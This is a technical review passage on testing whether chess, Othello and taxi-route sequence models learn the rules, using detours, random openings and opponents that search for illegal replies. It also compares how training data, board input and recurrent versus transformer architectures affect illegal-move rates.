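Differences between training runs matter more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the language model BERT several times on the same task. The models scored similarly on familiar data but varied widely on unfamiliar data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts. For a counting task, they trained on sequences of length up to 30 and tested on sequences of length 60. At some model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer sequences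 and a group that did badly. Gated DeltaNet's sudden failure to count could likewise be peculiar to one training run.

The best of several runs may also score higher only because it happened to suit the test examples. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), image-recognition networks trained from different random starts averaged 94.42% on a test, but some scored above 95%. A tester who picks the best run should therefore score it again on games not used to choose it.

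For comparisons of whole designs, such as transformers and recurrent networks, *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) recommends varying the other training settings as well as the random start, because changing the random start alone covers only a small part of what each design can produce.

The gap is much more certain than the ranking of the models. Walker and Lyons tested 16 main configurations and 12 simplified recurrent networks. All 28 scored lower on the length-matched random games than on human games, which an unlucky training run could not explain. But the largest SLiCE and the largest transformer differ by less than a percentage point on the matched games, so retraining both could reverse their order.

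## Forcing the model off familiar lines: detours, random openings and adversarial opponents

In the chess benchmark, the model's predictions have no effect on the recorded games it reads. But when a next-move model plays both sides, its own moves may keep it on familiar lines and hide its failures.

For example, a model trained on human games may often err when a king has moved to the middle of the board in the opening. Recorded random games would reveal the weakness, but if the model castles as most people do, the position never arises in its own games. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that models trained on large collections of good games benefit from avoiding unfamiliar positions in this way. Such models give most of their probability to a few sensible moves, which lead to more positions like those in training.

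To see how a model plays outside familiar lines, a tester has to force it off them by replacing some of its moves, starting from a strange opening, or playing against it and looking for moves that cause errors.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues tested their taxi models and the two Othello models with detours. In Othello, the procedure works like this:

1. The model proposes its most probable move.
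2. With probability p, the tester replaces it with a legal move. For *random detours*, the tester draws this move from all the legal ones. For *adversarial detours*, the tester takes the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability.
3. The model reads the game so far, including any replacements, and proposes the next move.
4. The game counts as valid if it reaches the end without an illegal move.

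The taxi version starts with an origin and a destination, and a trip counts as valid only if it ends at the destination. Each detour must leave the destination reachable within 100 moves. The table shows what share of games or trips were valid with random detours.

| Model | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
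| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The championship model looks as good as the synthetic one when it plays without detours. A 1% chance of a detour per move is enough to reveal a difference, even though most games then have no detour. An Othello game lasts about 60 moves, so the chance of at least one detour is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. At this detour rate, 34% of the championship model's games failed. If every game without a detour was valid, as in the run with detours turned off, then about three quarters of the games with a detour failed.

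That estimate is rough. The standard error of 5 percentage points suggests about 100 games per setting, and the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. A random detour may also match the move the model proposed and so change nothing. The share of games that failed after a real change is therefore probably a little higher than the estimate.

Suppose each detour independently ruins a game with probability d, so that a 60-move game survives with probability (1 − pd)⁶⁰. The 66% survival rate at p = 1% gives d ≈ 0.7, which predicts that about 1% of games survive at p = 10%. The observed figure is 5%, with a standard error of 2 points. A single detour therefore seems to be usually enough to make the championship model fail.

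The taxi model trained on shortest routes is at least as fragile. Its training trips average about 38 turns, so a 1% detour rate should affect about 32% of trips of that length. The share of valid trips fell by 30 points, which means nearly every affected trip failed.

In most cases, adversarial detours did little more damage than random ones. The championship model completed 70% of games when adversarial detours replaced 1% of moves, and 1% of games when they replaced 10%. The synthetic model completed at least 96% of games with either kind of detour. Only the taxi model trained on random walks showed a clear difference between the two, and only when detours were frequent. When detours replaced 75% of moves, it completed 74% of trips with random detours and 51% with adversarial ones.

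Random detours don't test the two Othello models equally, because they are unfamiliar only to the championship model. The synthetic model trained on random legal moves, so a game with a random move added is still like the games it trained on. Its high score shows that it handles this kind of play reliably. The championship model trained on different games and far fewer of them, so we can't tell from this test whether the kind of games or the number made it fragile.

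Other researchers have since used detours as a benchmark for new training methods. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses a 1% detour rate and excludes the model's top choice, so every detour changes the route. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) applies the test to models trained on random walks, because their failures are less likely to come from trouble planning the shortest route.

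### Why detours make the taxi model fail

Vafa and colleagues attributed the fragility to an incoherent internal map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, instead found an accurate map of intersections and streets inside the random-walk model and showed that the model uses it. When they changed the intersection encoded in the network, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new intersection.

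In their account, the model fails because it loses track of the taxi's position on that map. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and the pattern for the current intersection is normally the strongest. When it weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model may output a turn that exists there but not at the taxi's real position.

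Repeated forced moves weakened the signal by taking the taxi into situations that training hardly covered, while a single forced move weakened it no more than a move the model had chosen. Beckmann and colleagues used adversarial detours, which mostly lead away from the destination, at 75% of moves. By move 60, the taxi was typically about 30 moves from its goal. In 32.3% of the positions in the detour test, the trip had lasted at least 40 moves and had at least 20 still to go, compared with only 0.4% of positions in ordinary held-out trips.

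To test this explanation, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of successful trips rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports the explanation, but the change removed only about a quarter of the failures. Some failures involve no illegal turn. In a larger run of 10,000 trips, the model made an illegal turn on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%.

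The model with the good internal map was trained on random walks. The method reliably identified 99.6% of intersections for that model, but only 12.7% for the model trained on shortest routes. A model trained on purposeful human games is more like the shortest-route model, so the favorable result may not apply to it.

The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether a model obeys the rules, because an illegal move after a legal sequence is a failure whatever caused it. But a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know the cause, since a missing map and a weak position signal call for different remedies. The developer can't tell from a detour score alone which problem the model has.

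### Random openings

A tester can also begin a game with random legal moves and let the model continue. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tried this with two models trained to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. The models played 5,000 games from the normal starting position and 5,000 after 20 random moves, all against the weakest setting of Stockfish.

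| Model | Normal start | After 20 random moves | After 20 random moves, with skill adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 million parameters | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

These win rates count a draw as half a win. The random openings cut the larger model's rate by three quarters, to 17%. Twenty random moves can leave one side far ahead, but if they favor each side equally often, they should pull the win rate toward 50%, so uneven positions alone wouldn't explain the drop. Having another program of similar strength play from the same positions would test this directly.

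In a blog post about the work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that the model was doing what it was trained to do. People who open a game with 20 senseless moves are probably weak players, and a good imitator should predict that they will keep playing badly. Karvonen had trained a probe to estimate from the network's activity whether a player was strong or weak. It classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as played by weak players.

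Karvonen then computed the average difference in network activity between games by strong and weak players and added it to the model's activity during play (the skill adjustment in the table). This restored about half of the lost win rate in both models. The other half remains unexplained. The models may really be worse in unfamiliar positions, or the adjustment may be too crude to bring out all of their ability.

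The experiment is often relevant to claims about unfamiliar play, but it measured wins. Weak players' bad moves are still legal, so imitating weak players can explain a lower win rate but not a higher rate of illegal moves. A test of whether a model follows the rules should therefore record illegal moves separately from wins.

If a model takes the board position as input, the tester can skip the opening and set up any position directly. Mészáros and colleagues used the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Their model's first move was legal in 96.45% of the 959 positions that differ from normal chess, and in 97.0% of 1,000 positions drawn from a wider set of shuffles without Chess960's restrictions on where the king and bishops may stand. These figures cover only one move per position, so they don't measure how often the model would play a whole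 game without an illegal move.

### Five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity test a model by playing against it. The opponent takes White and always makes legal moves, and the model replies as Black with its most probable move. They compare five rules for choosing White's moves:

| Opponent | Which legal move White plays |
|---|---|
| Sequence model move | The one the model itself gives the highest probability |
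| Random move | Any, with equal probability |
| Adversarial detours | The one the model gives the lowest probability |
| Board state oracle | The one after which a probe's reading of the board is most wrong |
| Illegal move oracle | The one after which some illegal reply has the highest probability |

Using the sequence model move for White is close to letting the model play itself, except that White never makes an illegal move. Random moves require no access to the model. Adversarial detours use the selection rule from Vafa and colleagues but apply it to every White move. They are meant to reach unfamiliar positions, but the rule doesn't account for whether the model is likely to err there.

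The board state oracle relies on the model choosing its moves from the same board that the probe reads. If that were true, confusing the probe should also make the model play illegal moves.

The illegal move oracle looks for errors directly. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, White has 27 legal moves. The oracle tries each one, reads the model's probabilities for Black's reply, and finds the illegal reply with the highest probability. In symbols, after a move list s it plays the legal move a that maximizes

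max M(b | s, a), taken over all replies b that are illegal after s and a

where M is the probability from the model. Suppose the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2% after most White moves but 30% after one of them. The oracle plays that one, even if a legal reply with 50% still ranks first. The model then replies legally, and the oracle repeats the search on its next turn. Each game takes about 10 to 20 times as much computing as one against an opponent that consults the model once per turn.

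Against every opponent except the random one, the same opening always leads to the same game, because both sides choose their moves deterministically. Balogh and Jelasity therefore started games from 1,000 different ten-ply openings taken from the model's training games. An attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or predicts that the game is over when legal moves remain. The success rate is the share of the 1,000 games in which the attack succeeds.

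### Familiar and random openings

The next-move model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 16 million Lichess games resisted attacks well from familiar openings. To check whether it had learned the rules, they repeated the attacks from 1,000 random openings of 20, 40 and 60 plies that did not occur in the training games.

| Opponent | Familiar, 10 plies | Random, 20 plies | Random, 40 plies | Random, 60 plies |
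|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Random move | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial detours | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board state oracle | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Illegal move oracle | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so chance could shift it by about two or three percentage points either way. The random opponent's success rate more than doubled after 20 random plies and was almost five times as high after 60. The illegal move oracle's success rate rose from about two games in five to more than five in six.

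Adversarial detours were no better than random moves at provoking illegal replies. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most low-probability moves are essentially random for the model. The board state oracle was weaker still, although it made the probe much less accurate. An opponent that seeks out illegal replies is far more effective than one that only makes the game unfamiliar.

The sequence model move is the odd one out. From familiar openings it succeeded more often than the random opponent, which seems to contradict the idea that a model's own play hides its failures. But most of its successes were false endings. The model made an illegal move in only 3.0% of games but wrongly predicted the end in 21.2%, possibly because so many Lichess games end in resignation. Against the random opponent, it made an illegal move in 4.9% of games and predicted a false ending in 2.4%. (The published breakdown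 leaves some successes unassigned.)

Games against the random opponent were also shorter, averaging about 50 plies after the opening, compared with about 85 against the sequence model. The tested model therefore made about 25 moves per game against the random opponent and 42 against the sequence model, which gives roughly 0.19 and 0.07 illegal moves per 100. By this estimate, a random opponent exposes nearly three times as many illegal moves per move played.

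Human-trained models may also look so reliable because these games are short. A model that plays well can probably checkmate a random opponent before it has had much chance to make an illegal move. Success per game therefore depends partly on playing strength, so testers should also report errors per model move.

Balogh and Jelasity interpret the results as evidence that the model gravitates toward familiar lines. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it shows that the model breaks the rules more often after strange openings but does not show that the model's own moves bring games back to familiar positions. A tester could test this directly by counting, at each ply after a random opening, how many positions or local arrangements of pieces also occur in the training games. If the count rises when the model chooses the moves and falls when they are random, the model's moves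 are leading games back toward familiar positions.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the openings differ in length. The familiar ones last ten plies and the random ones at least 20, so the games start at different stages. Ten extra plies seem unlikely to explain why the illegal move oracle's success rate rose from 38.5% to 66.7%, but testing human openings of 20, 40 and 60 plies would show whether they do.

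Models can also fail because a game runs longer than any in training. Balogh and Jelasity's training games had at most 150 plies, and many of their models failed abruptly beyond that point. This was most common in models trained to spread their probability over all legal moves. The Lichess version of these models broke a rule in 91.4% of its games against the random opponent, but its games lasted more than 130 plies on average after the opening. To learn about unfamiliar positions, a tester should stop each game at the longest length in training, or report errors before and after that point separately.

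### How the model can be 99.85% legal and still fail most games

On unseen Lichess games, 99.85% of the same model's moves are legal. The other models trained on the largest collections score between 99.75% and 99.98% on unseen games of their own kind. These figures are compatible with the strongest opponent's 86.4% success rate because they measure the share of moves that are legal, while an attack succeeds if a game contains even one violation.

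If a model errs independently with probability e on each move, the chance of at least one error in n moves is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.15%, or one illegal move in 667, the chance of at least one illegal move is 3.7% over 25 moves, 5.8% over 40 and 14% over 100, even if the positions stay familiar.

The difference in counting explains only part of the result. After 60 random plies, the model failed in 49.5% of games against the random opponent and 86.4% against the illegal move oracle. If it made 40 moves per game and its errors were independent, it erred on about 1.7% and 4.9% of its moves, which means roughly 98% and 95% of its moves were legal. Both conditions are assumptions, but the error rate has clearly risen well above 0.15%.

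These percentages sound much less alarming than 49.5% and 86.4%, although they describe the same games. Which figure is more useful depends on what happens after an illegal move. If a program can reject the move and ask for another, the rate per move indicates how often it will have to do so. If one illegal move forfeits the game or corrupts everything that follows, the share of failed games matters more.

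### When the model samples its moves

In all of these games, the model played its most probable move. Programs that sample moves instead usually remove the least likely options first. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The program then draws one of the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

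Balogh and Jelasity repeated their attacks on the Lichess model with k = 4 and with p = 0.9, from the same familiar openings. They played each set of games three times and averaged the results.

| Opponent | Most probable move | Top-k, k = 4 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random move | 10.7% | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Sequence model move | 28.7% | 62.3% | 50.7% |

The illegal move oracle's success rate also rose, from about 38.5% to 65.4% with top-k sampling. Sampling exposes errors that rank just below the model's top choice, and it can guarantee that some illegal options stay available. The model picks a move's starting square first, then its destination. If it has picked a king with two legal destinations, the four most probable tokens must include at least two illegal ones. Their probabilities may be tiny, but the program could draw one each time this happens.

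The illegal move oracle uses only the probability of the most likely illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity also tried a version that maximizes the total probability of all illegal replies. It succeeded more often than the original when the model always played its top choice (48.1% of games versus about 38.5%), but less often when the model used top-k sampling (56.1% versus 65.4%). This is surprising because the original seems better suited to a model that plays its top choice, and the new version to one that samples. Balogh and Jelasity suspect a mismatch between the sampling, which works on one token at a time, and the search, which works on whole moves.

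Networks of this kind normally give every token some positive probability, so a program that samples without removing any tokens can't be sound. The tester can only estimate how often it makes an illegal move. Because sampling can produce different games from the same opening, the estimate requires several games per opening, and its uncertainty has to account for the fact that games from the same opening aren't independent.

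### What a search can and cannot prove

A successful attack produces a counterexample to soundness that anyone with the model can replay, as long as the model always plays its top choice. It does not measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use, where nobody chooses White's moves to cause an error.

An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. If an opponent causes no violations in 1,000 games, the rule of three puts the model's violation rate below about 0.3% for that opponent and that kind of opening, but another opponent may still succeed. In games against the Lichess model from familiar openings, the board state oracle found a violation in about 6% of games, the illegal move oracle in about 38.5%, and the version that adds up all illegal replies in 48.1%. A better search might find more.

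The illegal move oracle has several limitations. It looks only one reply ahead and never takes back a White move that turns out not to help. It also controls only White, so Black's king and pawns reach unusual squares only if the model moves them there. Random openings partly make up for this by scattering both sides' pieces before the attack begins.

A tester can guarantee legal play to a fixed depth by checking every line to that depth. If the model plays Black and always picks its top choice, it has one reply to each position, so only White's choices branch. With about 30 legal moves per turn, White can choose its next three moves from a given opening in about 27,000 ways, few enough to test them all. If every reply is legal, the model is certain to reply legally to any three White moves from that opening. Checking five moves already requires about 24 million lines, so the guarantee can't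 extend far into the game.

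## What widens or narrows the gap: training games, model input and architecture

Developers can also use these tests to decide how to build a model. Ideally, they would train two models that differ in one choice and test both the same way. Published comparisons rarely isolate one choice, and some of the best-known ones change two or three things at once.

### Othello: the kind of games or the number of games

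Li and colleagues trained one Othello model on championship games and another on random legal games. When each was tested on unseen games of the kind it was trained on, the championship model ranked an illegal move highest 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game model. This gap may reflect the amount of training data rather than the use of expert games. The championship collection combined 7,605 games from one website with 132,921 from another, and an 80:20 split left about 112,000 for training. The random-game model was trained on 20 million games, about 178 times as many.

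The LessWrong post *Large language models learn to represent the world* (gjm, 2023) first suggested that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. In the comments, Vaniver proposed that several rulebooks might be consistent with expert play, because experts never play many legal moves. Another commenter gave an example from chess, where pawns nearly always promote to queens. Someone who learned only by watching grandmasters might need far more than 1,000 games to be sure which other pieces the rules allow.

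gjm replied that a model with too strict a rulebook would avoid some legal moves, but its top move would still be legal. By then gjm had noticed how much larger the synthetic set was and thought this the more likely cause, though the comment put the ratio at only 14 to 1. gjm also regretted that the paper had not included a synthetic training set as small as the championship one.

In the "skewed" experiment, Li and colleagues left out every game that began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was 0.02%, so that omission isn't enough to cause a 5% error rate. But the training set had 20 million games, all random after the first move, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a small training set or purposeful play.

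*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* supplies the comparison that gjm wanted. It trained seven types of language model on parts of the same two collections. The table gives the share of illegal top moves for GPT-2, trained from scratch and tested on unseen games of the same kind:

| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
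| About 120,000 (all championship games not used for testing) | 5.6% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 13.6% |
| 2 million | not tested | 10.4% |
| Full synthetic set | not tested | under 0.1% |

With 20,000 training games each, all seven types of model made fewer errors when trained on championship games. The number of games therefore explains the original contrast much better than the kind of play does. In expert games, a few sensible moves stand out in most positions, so a model can pick a legal move without knowing all the other legal moves.

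The individual figures are less certain, because error rates sometimes rose with more data. The BART model's error rate, for example, went from 14.2% with 200,000 synthetic games to 16.3% with 2 million. Larger versions of the models made fewer errors when trained on 20,000 games, so gjm's first idea, about network size, may be part of the explanation.

All these results come from familiar games, so they don't explain why the championship model usually failed after a single detour while the synthetic one hardly ever did. To find out, a tester could train a model on 112,000 synthetic games and run the same detours. That model would often make errors even without detours, so it would be more useful to measure how much its error rate rises after one.

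### Chess: why the model trained on random games failed more often

Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on more similar amounts of data, one on 10 million random games (about 0.97 billion moves) and another on 16 million Lichess games (1.14 billion moves). On unseen games of their own kind, 99.86% of the random-trained model's moves were legal, as were 99.85% of the Lichess model's. Against an opponent that moves at random, the random-trained model broke a rule in 67.3% of games, compared with 10.7% for the Lichess model, although one would expect the random-trained model to do better there.

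Both models started from familiar openings, which for the Lichess model meant human ones. When the Lichess model started from positions reached by 60 random plies instead, its failure rate was 49.5%. The choice of opening therefore explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The length of the games and the kinds of failure matter at least as much:

| Against the random opponent | Trained on random games | Trained on Lichess games |
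|---|---|---|
| Games with any failure | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Failures recorded as illegal moves | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Failures recorded as false endings | 16.4% | 2.4% |
| Failures in neither category | 41.6% | 3.4% |
| Average plies after the opening | 106.5 | 50.4 |
| Recorded illegal moves per 100 model moves | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The last row is calculated from the others, assuming the model makes half of the moves after the opening. By this measure, the two models are about equally reliable, and both rates are close to the 0.14% and 0.15% in ordinary test games. If all the failures in neither category were also illegal moves, the rates would be 0.96 and 0.33 per 100 moves, and the random-trained model would be clearly worse. The published figures don't show which calculation is right.

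Many of the unexplained failures may come from the 150-ply limit on training games, beyond which many of these models fail abruptly. A model doesn't learn to win from random games, so its own games often approach the limit, while the Lichess model can checkmate a random opponent early. An Othello game ends after about 60 moves whoever is playing, so the Othello models didn't have this problem. That could be why random training games looked so much better in Othello than in chess.

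The ranking also depends on the opponent. When the models finished games entirely by themselves, the model trained on random games failed in 26.3% of them and the model trained on Lichess games in 42.7%. Equalizing the number of training games does not produce a clear winner either. With 500,000 training games each, a model trained on random games failed more often against the random opponent than one trained on a database of high-quality games (95.4% versus 82.3%), but it had fewer failures recorded as illegal moves (60.9% versus 72.4%).

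### Training on every legal move

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to predict all the legal moves instead of the one the player made. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, Black can move 12 pieces, so the training target gives each of their squares a probability of 1/12. If the move starts on f8, each of the bishop's five destinations gets 1/5. Every illegal square gets zero, so the target explicitly marks which moves are illegal, which a game record does not.

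For the Lichess games, this reduced the share of illegal moves in ordinary tests from 0.15% to 0.02% and raised the share of finished games that the model recognized as over from 31% to 61%. For the 10 million random games, the share of legal moves hardly changed (99.86% before, 99.85% after), perhaps because any legal move can already appear in random play.

Against the random opponent, however, the Lichess model failed far more often with the new target, probably because its games lasted so long. The new target does not distinguish brilliant moves from blunders, so the model no longer learns to play well. The rate of recorded illegal moves rose only from 0.19 to 0.23 per 100 model moves.

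With the new target, neither the Lichess model nor the random-trained model learned to choose good moves, and they failed at similar rates, 91.4% and 87.4% respectively. The Lichess model's earlier advantage over the random-trained model therefore seems to have come largely from its playing style, which kept games short and familiar, rather than from better knowledge of the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity interpret the longer games as a sign that models trained on all legal moves are harder to break. But a model that can't win also plays longer games, so the Lichess results don't show that these models are harder to break. The random-trained models offer better evidence because neither version plays to win. Against the opponent that searches for illegal replies, games lasted 81 plies on average for the version trained on all legal moves and 51 for the other. Nearly all of these games still ended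 in a failure.

Another variation has the model predict the board as well as the next move. Balogh and Jelasity call its effect on soundness negligible, and from familiar openings it was small. After random openings, their results for the Lichess model look more favorable:

| Opponent and opening | Next move only | Next move and board |
|---|---|---|
| Random, after 20 random plies | 24.4% | 22.1% |
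| Random, after 60 random plies | 49.5% | 34.3% |
| Search for illegal replies, after 20 random plies | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| Search for illegal replies, after 60 random plies | 86.4% | 79.7% |

A difference of 15 percentage points is far larger than chance would produce in 1,000 games per model. It could still come from random variation between training runs, since Balogh and Jelasity trained each version only once.

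### Keeping weak players' games

Developers might discard games by weak players to build a stronger chess model. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, tried this with a 28-million-parameter model that reads only the moves. They trained one version on 9.6 million Lichess games by players of all ratings. They trained the other on fast games by strong players, plus puzzles and some extra material meant to help it track the board. The two versions had similar numbers of training sequences.

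Filtering raised the share of illegal moves from 1.06% to 1.82%. On validation games by players of all ratings, the filtered model's rate was 2.49%. The filtered model predicted human moves more accurately in openings (53.8%, up from 50.0%) but less accurately in endgames (40.4%, down from 46.8%). A model with 58 million parameters, trained only on games by players rated above 2000, had an even higher illegal-move rate of 2.68%.

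Li and Jiang attribute the result to the strange positions that weak players create, which they say give the model practice in working out where the pieces are. Probes of the model's board representation gave this some support. Their accuracy per square was almost the same for both versions in standard positions (97.57% and 97.51%), but in nonstandard positions it was 92.78% without filtering and 91.45% with it.

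This chess comparison is better evidence about narrow play than the original Othello comparison because the amounts of data are similar, though the supplements still make it imperfect and all the test positions come from human games. The Othello models trained on equal-sized sets were each tested on different games, which may explain why narrower training games led to fewer errors there but more in chess. The chess figures of 1.06% and 2.49% come from the same test games, which included positions that the filtered model's training had largely excluded.

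Only 0.22% of moves were illegal for a model with 120 million parameters trained on 50 million games by players of all ratings. Li and Jiang credit the larger network, but the number of training games also grew fivefold, so the effect of each is unknown.

They also offer a rough formula for how far into a game a model stays reliable. If the number of reachable positions multiplies by b with each step, N training games provide about N/bᵗ examples of each position at depth t. Reliability runs out when this falls below some minimum k, at

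t* = log(N/k) / log b

With b = 2, for example, five times as many games would extend the reliable part by only 2.3 steps. The formula is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a model needs repeated examples of each position, whereas the state models of Walker and Lyons handled new human positions almost perfectly.

A developer can give weak players' games less weight in training instead of removing them. When Li and Jiang weighted the strongest players' games about 20 times as heavily as the weakest players', the large model's rate of illegal moves rose only from 0.22% to 0.26%. The weighted version beat the unweighted one by 41 wins to 24, with 35 draws.

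With a ratio of about 200 to 1 and twice as many games, the model made no illegal moves in the validation test but played worse. Li and Jiang blame poor state tracking, even though illegal moves are their main measure of it. Either the validation games were too familiar to expose the problem, or something else made the model play badly. A test on random legal games could help show which.

### Showing the model the board

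One commenter in the LessWrong discussion predicted that illegal moves would fall much closer to zero if a model received the full position instead of a list of moves. Mészáros and colleagues' 270-million-parameter model receives the full position, and it made no illegal moves on 2,000 familiar positions.

The next table shows how it did elsewhere. "Unfamiliar" means boards with extra pieces or same-colored bishops, which the training data excluded. The last column gives the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row, assuming every move has the same, independent chance of being illegal.

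| Test | Legal moves | 40 legal moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Whole games of standard chess | 99.92% | 97% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar boards | 99.60% | 85% |
| Whole games of Chess960 | 99.36% | 77% |
| Other boards with same-colored bishops | 97.60% | 38% |
| Other boards with extra pieces | 97.20% | 32% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 97.00% | 30% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 24% |
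| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.20% | 2% |

A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026), describes this as robust rule-based reasoning, which is fair for single moves on boards that never occurred in training. But if a program needs 40 legal moves in a row, a model with a 97% rate would make at least one illegal move in about 70% of games. The model's rate over whole games is much better than its rate on starting positions, because the first move of a Chess960 game is harder for it than later ones.

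All four errors on the unfamiliar puzzles were attempts to move a *pinned* piece, which must stay where it is because it shields the king from attack. The puzzles included 342 positions with a pinned piece, so the model usually got these right.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar boards, meaning those with extra pieces or same-colored bishops, may explain the model's illegal moves in standard games, but most of these moves probably happened on other boards. In those games, 0.08% of the model's moves were illegal, and only 0.29% of the boards on its turn were unfamiliar. To account for all the illegal moves, the model would have had to err on more than a quarter of the unfamiliar boards, compared with less than 3% in the separate tests.

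The results suggest that models that read only moves are weak at tracking the board state. A model that receives the board can apply much of what it has learned to positions unlike any in its training, so move-only models may fail mainly because they lose track of the pieces. The state models of Walker and Lyons lose track of the pieces in long random games, even though they train on correct boards.

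The numbers are less decisive than this argument. A model that makes no errors on 2,000 boards could still have a true error rate of up to 0.15%, the rate that Balogh and Jelasity found for their move-only Lichess model. By the earlier estimate, roughly 98% of the move-only model's moves against a random opponent were still legal after 60 random plies, which is no worse than the board-reading model's 97% on unfamiliar boards.

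The two models also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the input. The board-reading model has about three times as many parameters and learned from 526 million positions labeled with Stockfish's preferred move, while the Lichess model learned from human moves. Their test positions are also unfamiliar in different ways. A fair experiment would train the same network on the same games, once with moves as input and once with boards, and test both versions on positions reached by the same random games.

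Supplying the board also has drawbacks. A single position doesn't show whether it has occurred before, and Mészáros and colleagues found that opponents could easily draw against their model by repeating positions. Keeping the board up to date also requires software that applies the effects of every move, and that software can usually list the legal moves and reject any others. For a chess product, rejecting illegal moves this way is more reliable than depending on the model never to make one.

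### Recurrent networks and transformers

Recurrent networks, with their stored state, seem well suited to following a game. On the length-matched random games, the models of Walker and Lyons predicted these shares of states exactly:

| Model | About 3 million parameters | About 8 million | About 18 million | About 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12.38% | 39.10% | 92.51% | 97.38% |
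| SLiCE | 19.44% | 74.65% | 94.40% | 96.60% |
| Mamba-3 | 26.47% | 81.62% | 97.52% | 99.03% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 23.68% | 88.43% | 98.06% | 98.71% |

The recurrent networks have a large advantage over the transformer at 8 million parameters, but it shrinks as the models grow. At the largest size, the transformer overtakes SLiCE. Mamba-3 still makes fewer than half as many errors as the transformer, although it has more parameters (43.3 million versus 36.7 million). Enlarging the transformer from 8 million to 18 million parameters helps more than replacing it with any of the recurrent designs at 8 million.

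Walker and Lyons also tested how the recurrent networks should update their state. In simplified form, the update is

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

where hₜ is the list of numbers stored after move xₜ. The matrix A controls how the old numbers carry over, and b adds new information. If A is diagonal, it can only rescale each number separately. The main version of SLiCE instead mixes numbers in blocks of eight, which allows it to swap two of them, for example.

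The signs of the eigenvalues also matter. In the parity task, for example, a network can store the answer as a sign and flip it by multiplying by −1 whenever a 1 arrives. Multiplying by a positive number cannot flip the sign. The main version of Gated DeltaNet allows negative eigenvalues, so it can reverse the sign of some stored information, while the restricted version allows only positive ones.

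The table shows how many percentage points the more flexible version gained on the length-matched random games:

| Comparison | About 3 million parameters | About 8 million | About 18 million | About 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiCE with blocks, compared with diagonal SLiCE | +9.62 | +22.18 | +7.51 | +5.34 |
| Mamba-3, compared with Mamba-2 | +3.37 | +13.20 | +3.33 | +3.23 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, compared with positive only | +1.15 | +8.05 | +2.00 | −0.15 |

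Some of these choices look almost irrelevant when models are tested only on human games. At the largest size, the version of SLiCE with blocks scored 99.95% on human games and 96.60% on random ones, while the diagonal version scored 99.33% and 91.26%. The version with blocks has more parameters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller one with 18.6 million parameters still scored 94.40% on random games, higher than the diagonal version with 27.2 million.

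Gated DeltaNet offers the cleanest comparison because both versions have the same number of parameters. Negative eigenvalues helped at the three smaller sizes but slightly hurt at the largest, where the version without them also got more complete games right (84.93% versus 82.07%). A deeper network may have other ways to do what negative eigenvalues make easy, or the small reversal may disappear on retraining.

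Smaller design changes can also matter. Balogh and Jelasity repeated their experiments with LLaMA, a newer type of transformer, at the same size as their GPT-2 models. The LLaMA model trained on Lichess games failed in 22.9% of games against the random opponent, compared with 10.7% for GPT-2. Against the opponent that searched for illegal replies, it failed in 65.9%, compared with about 38.5% for GPT-2. When the opponent played the model's own preferred moves, the two failure rates were almost equal, at 28.0% and 28.7%.

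## Applying the tests to general-purpose language models and learned simulators

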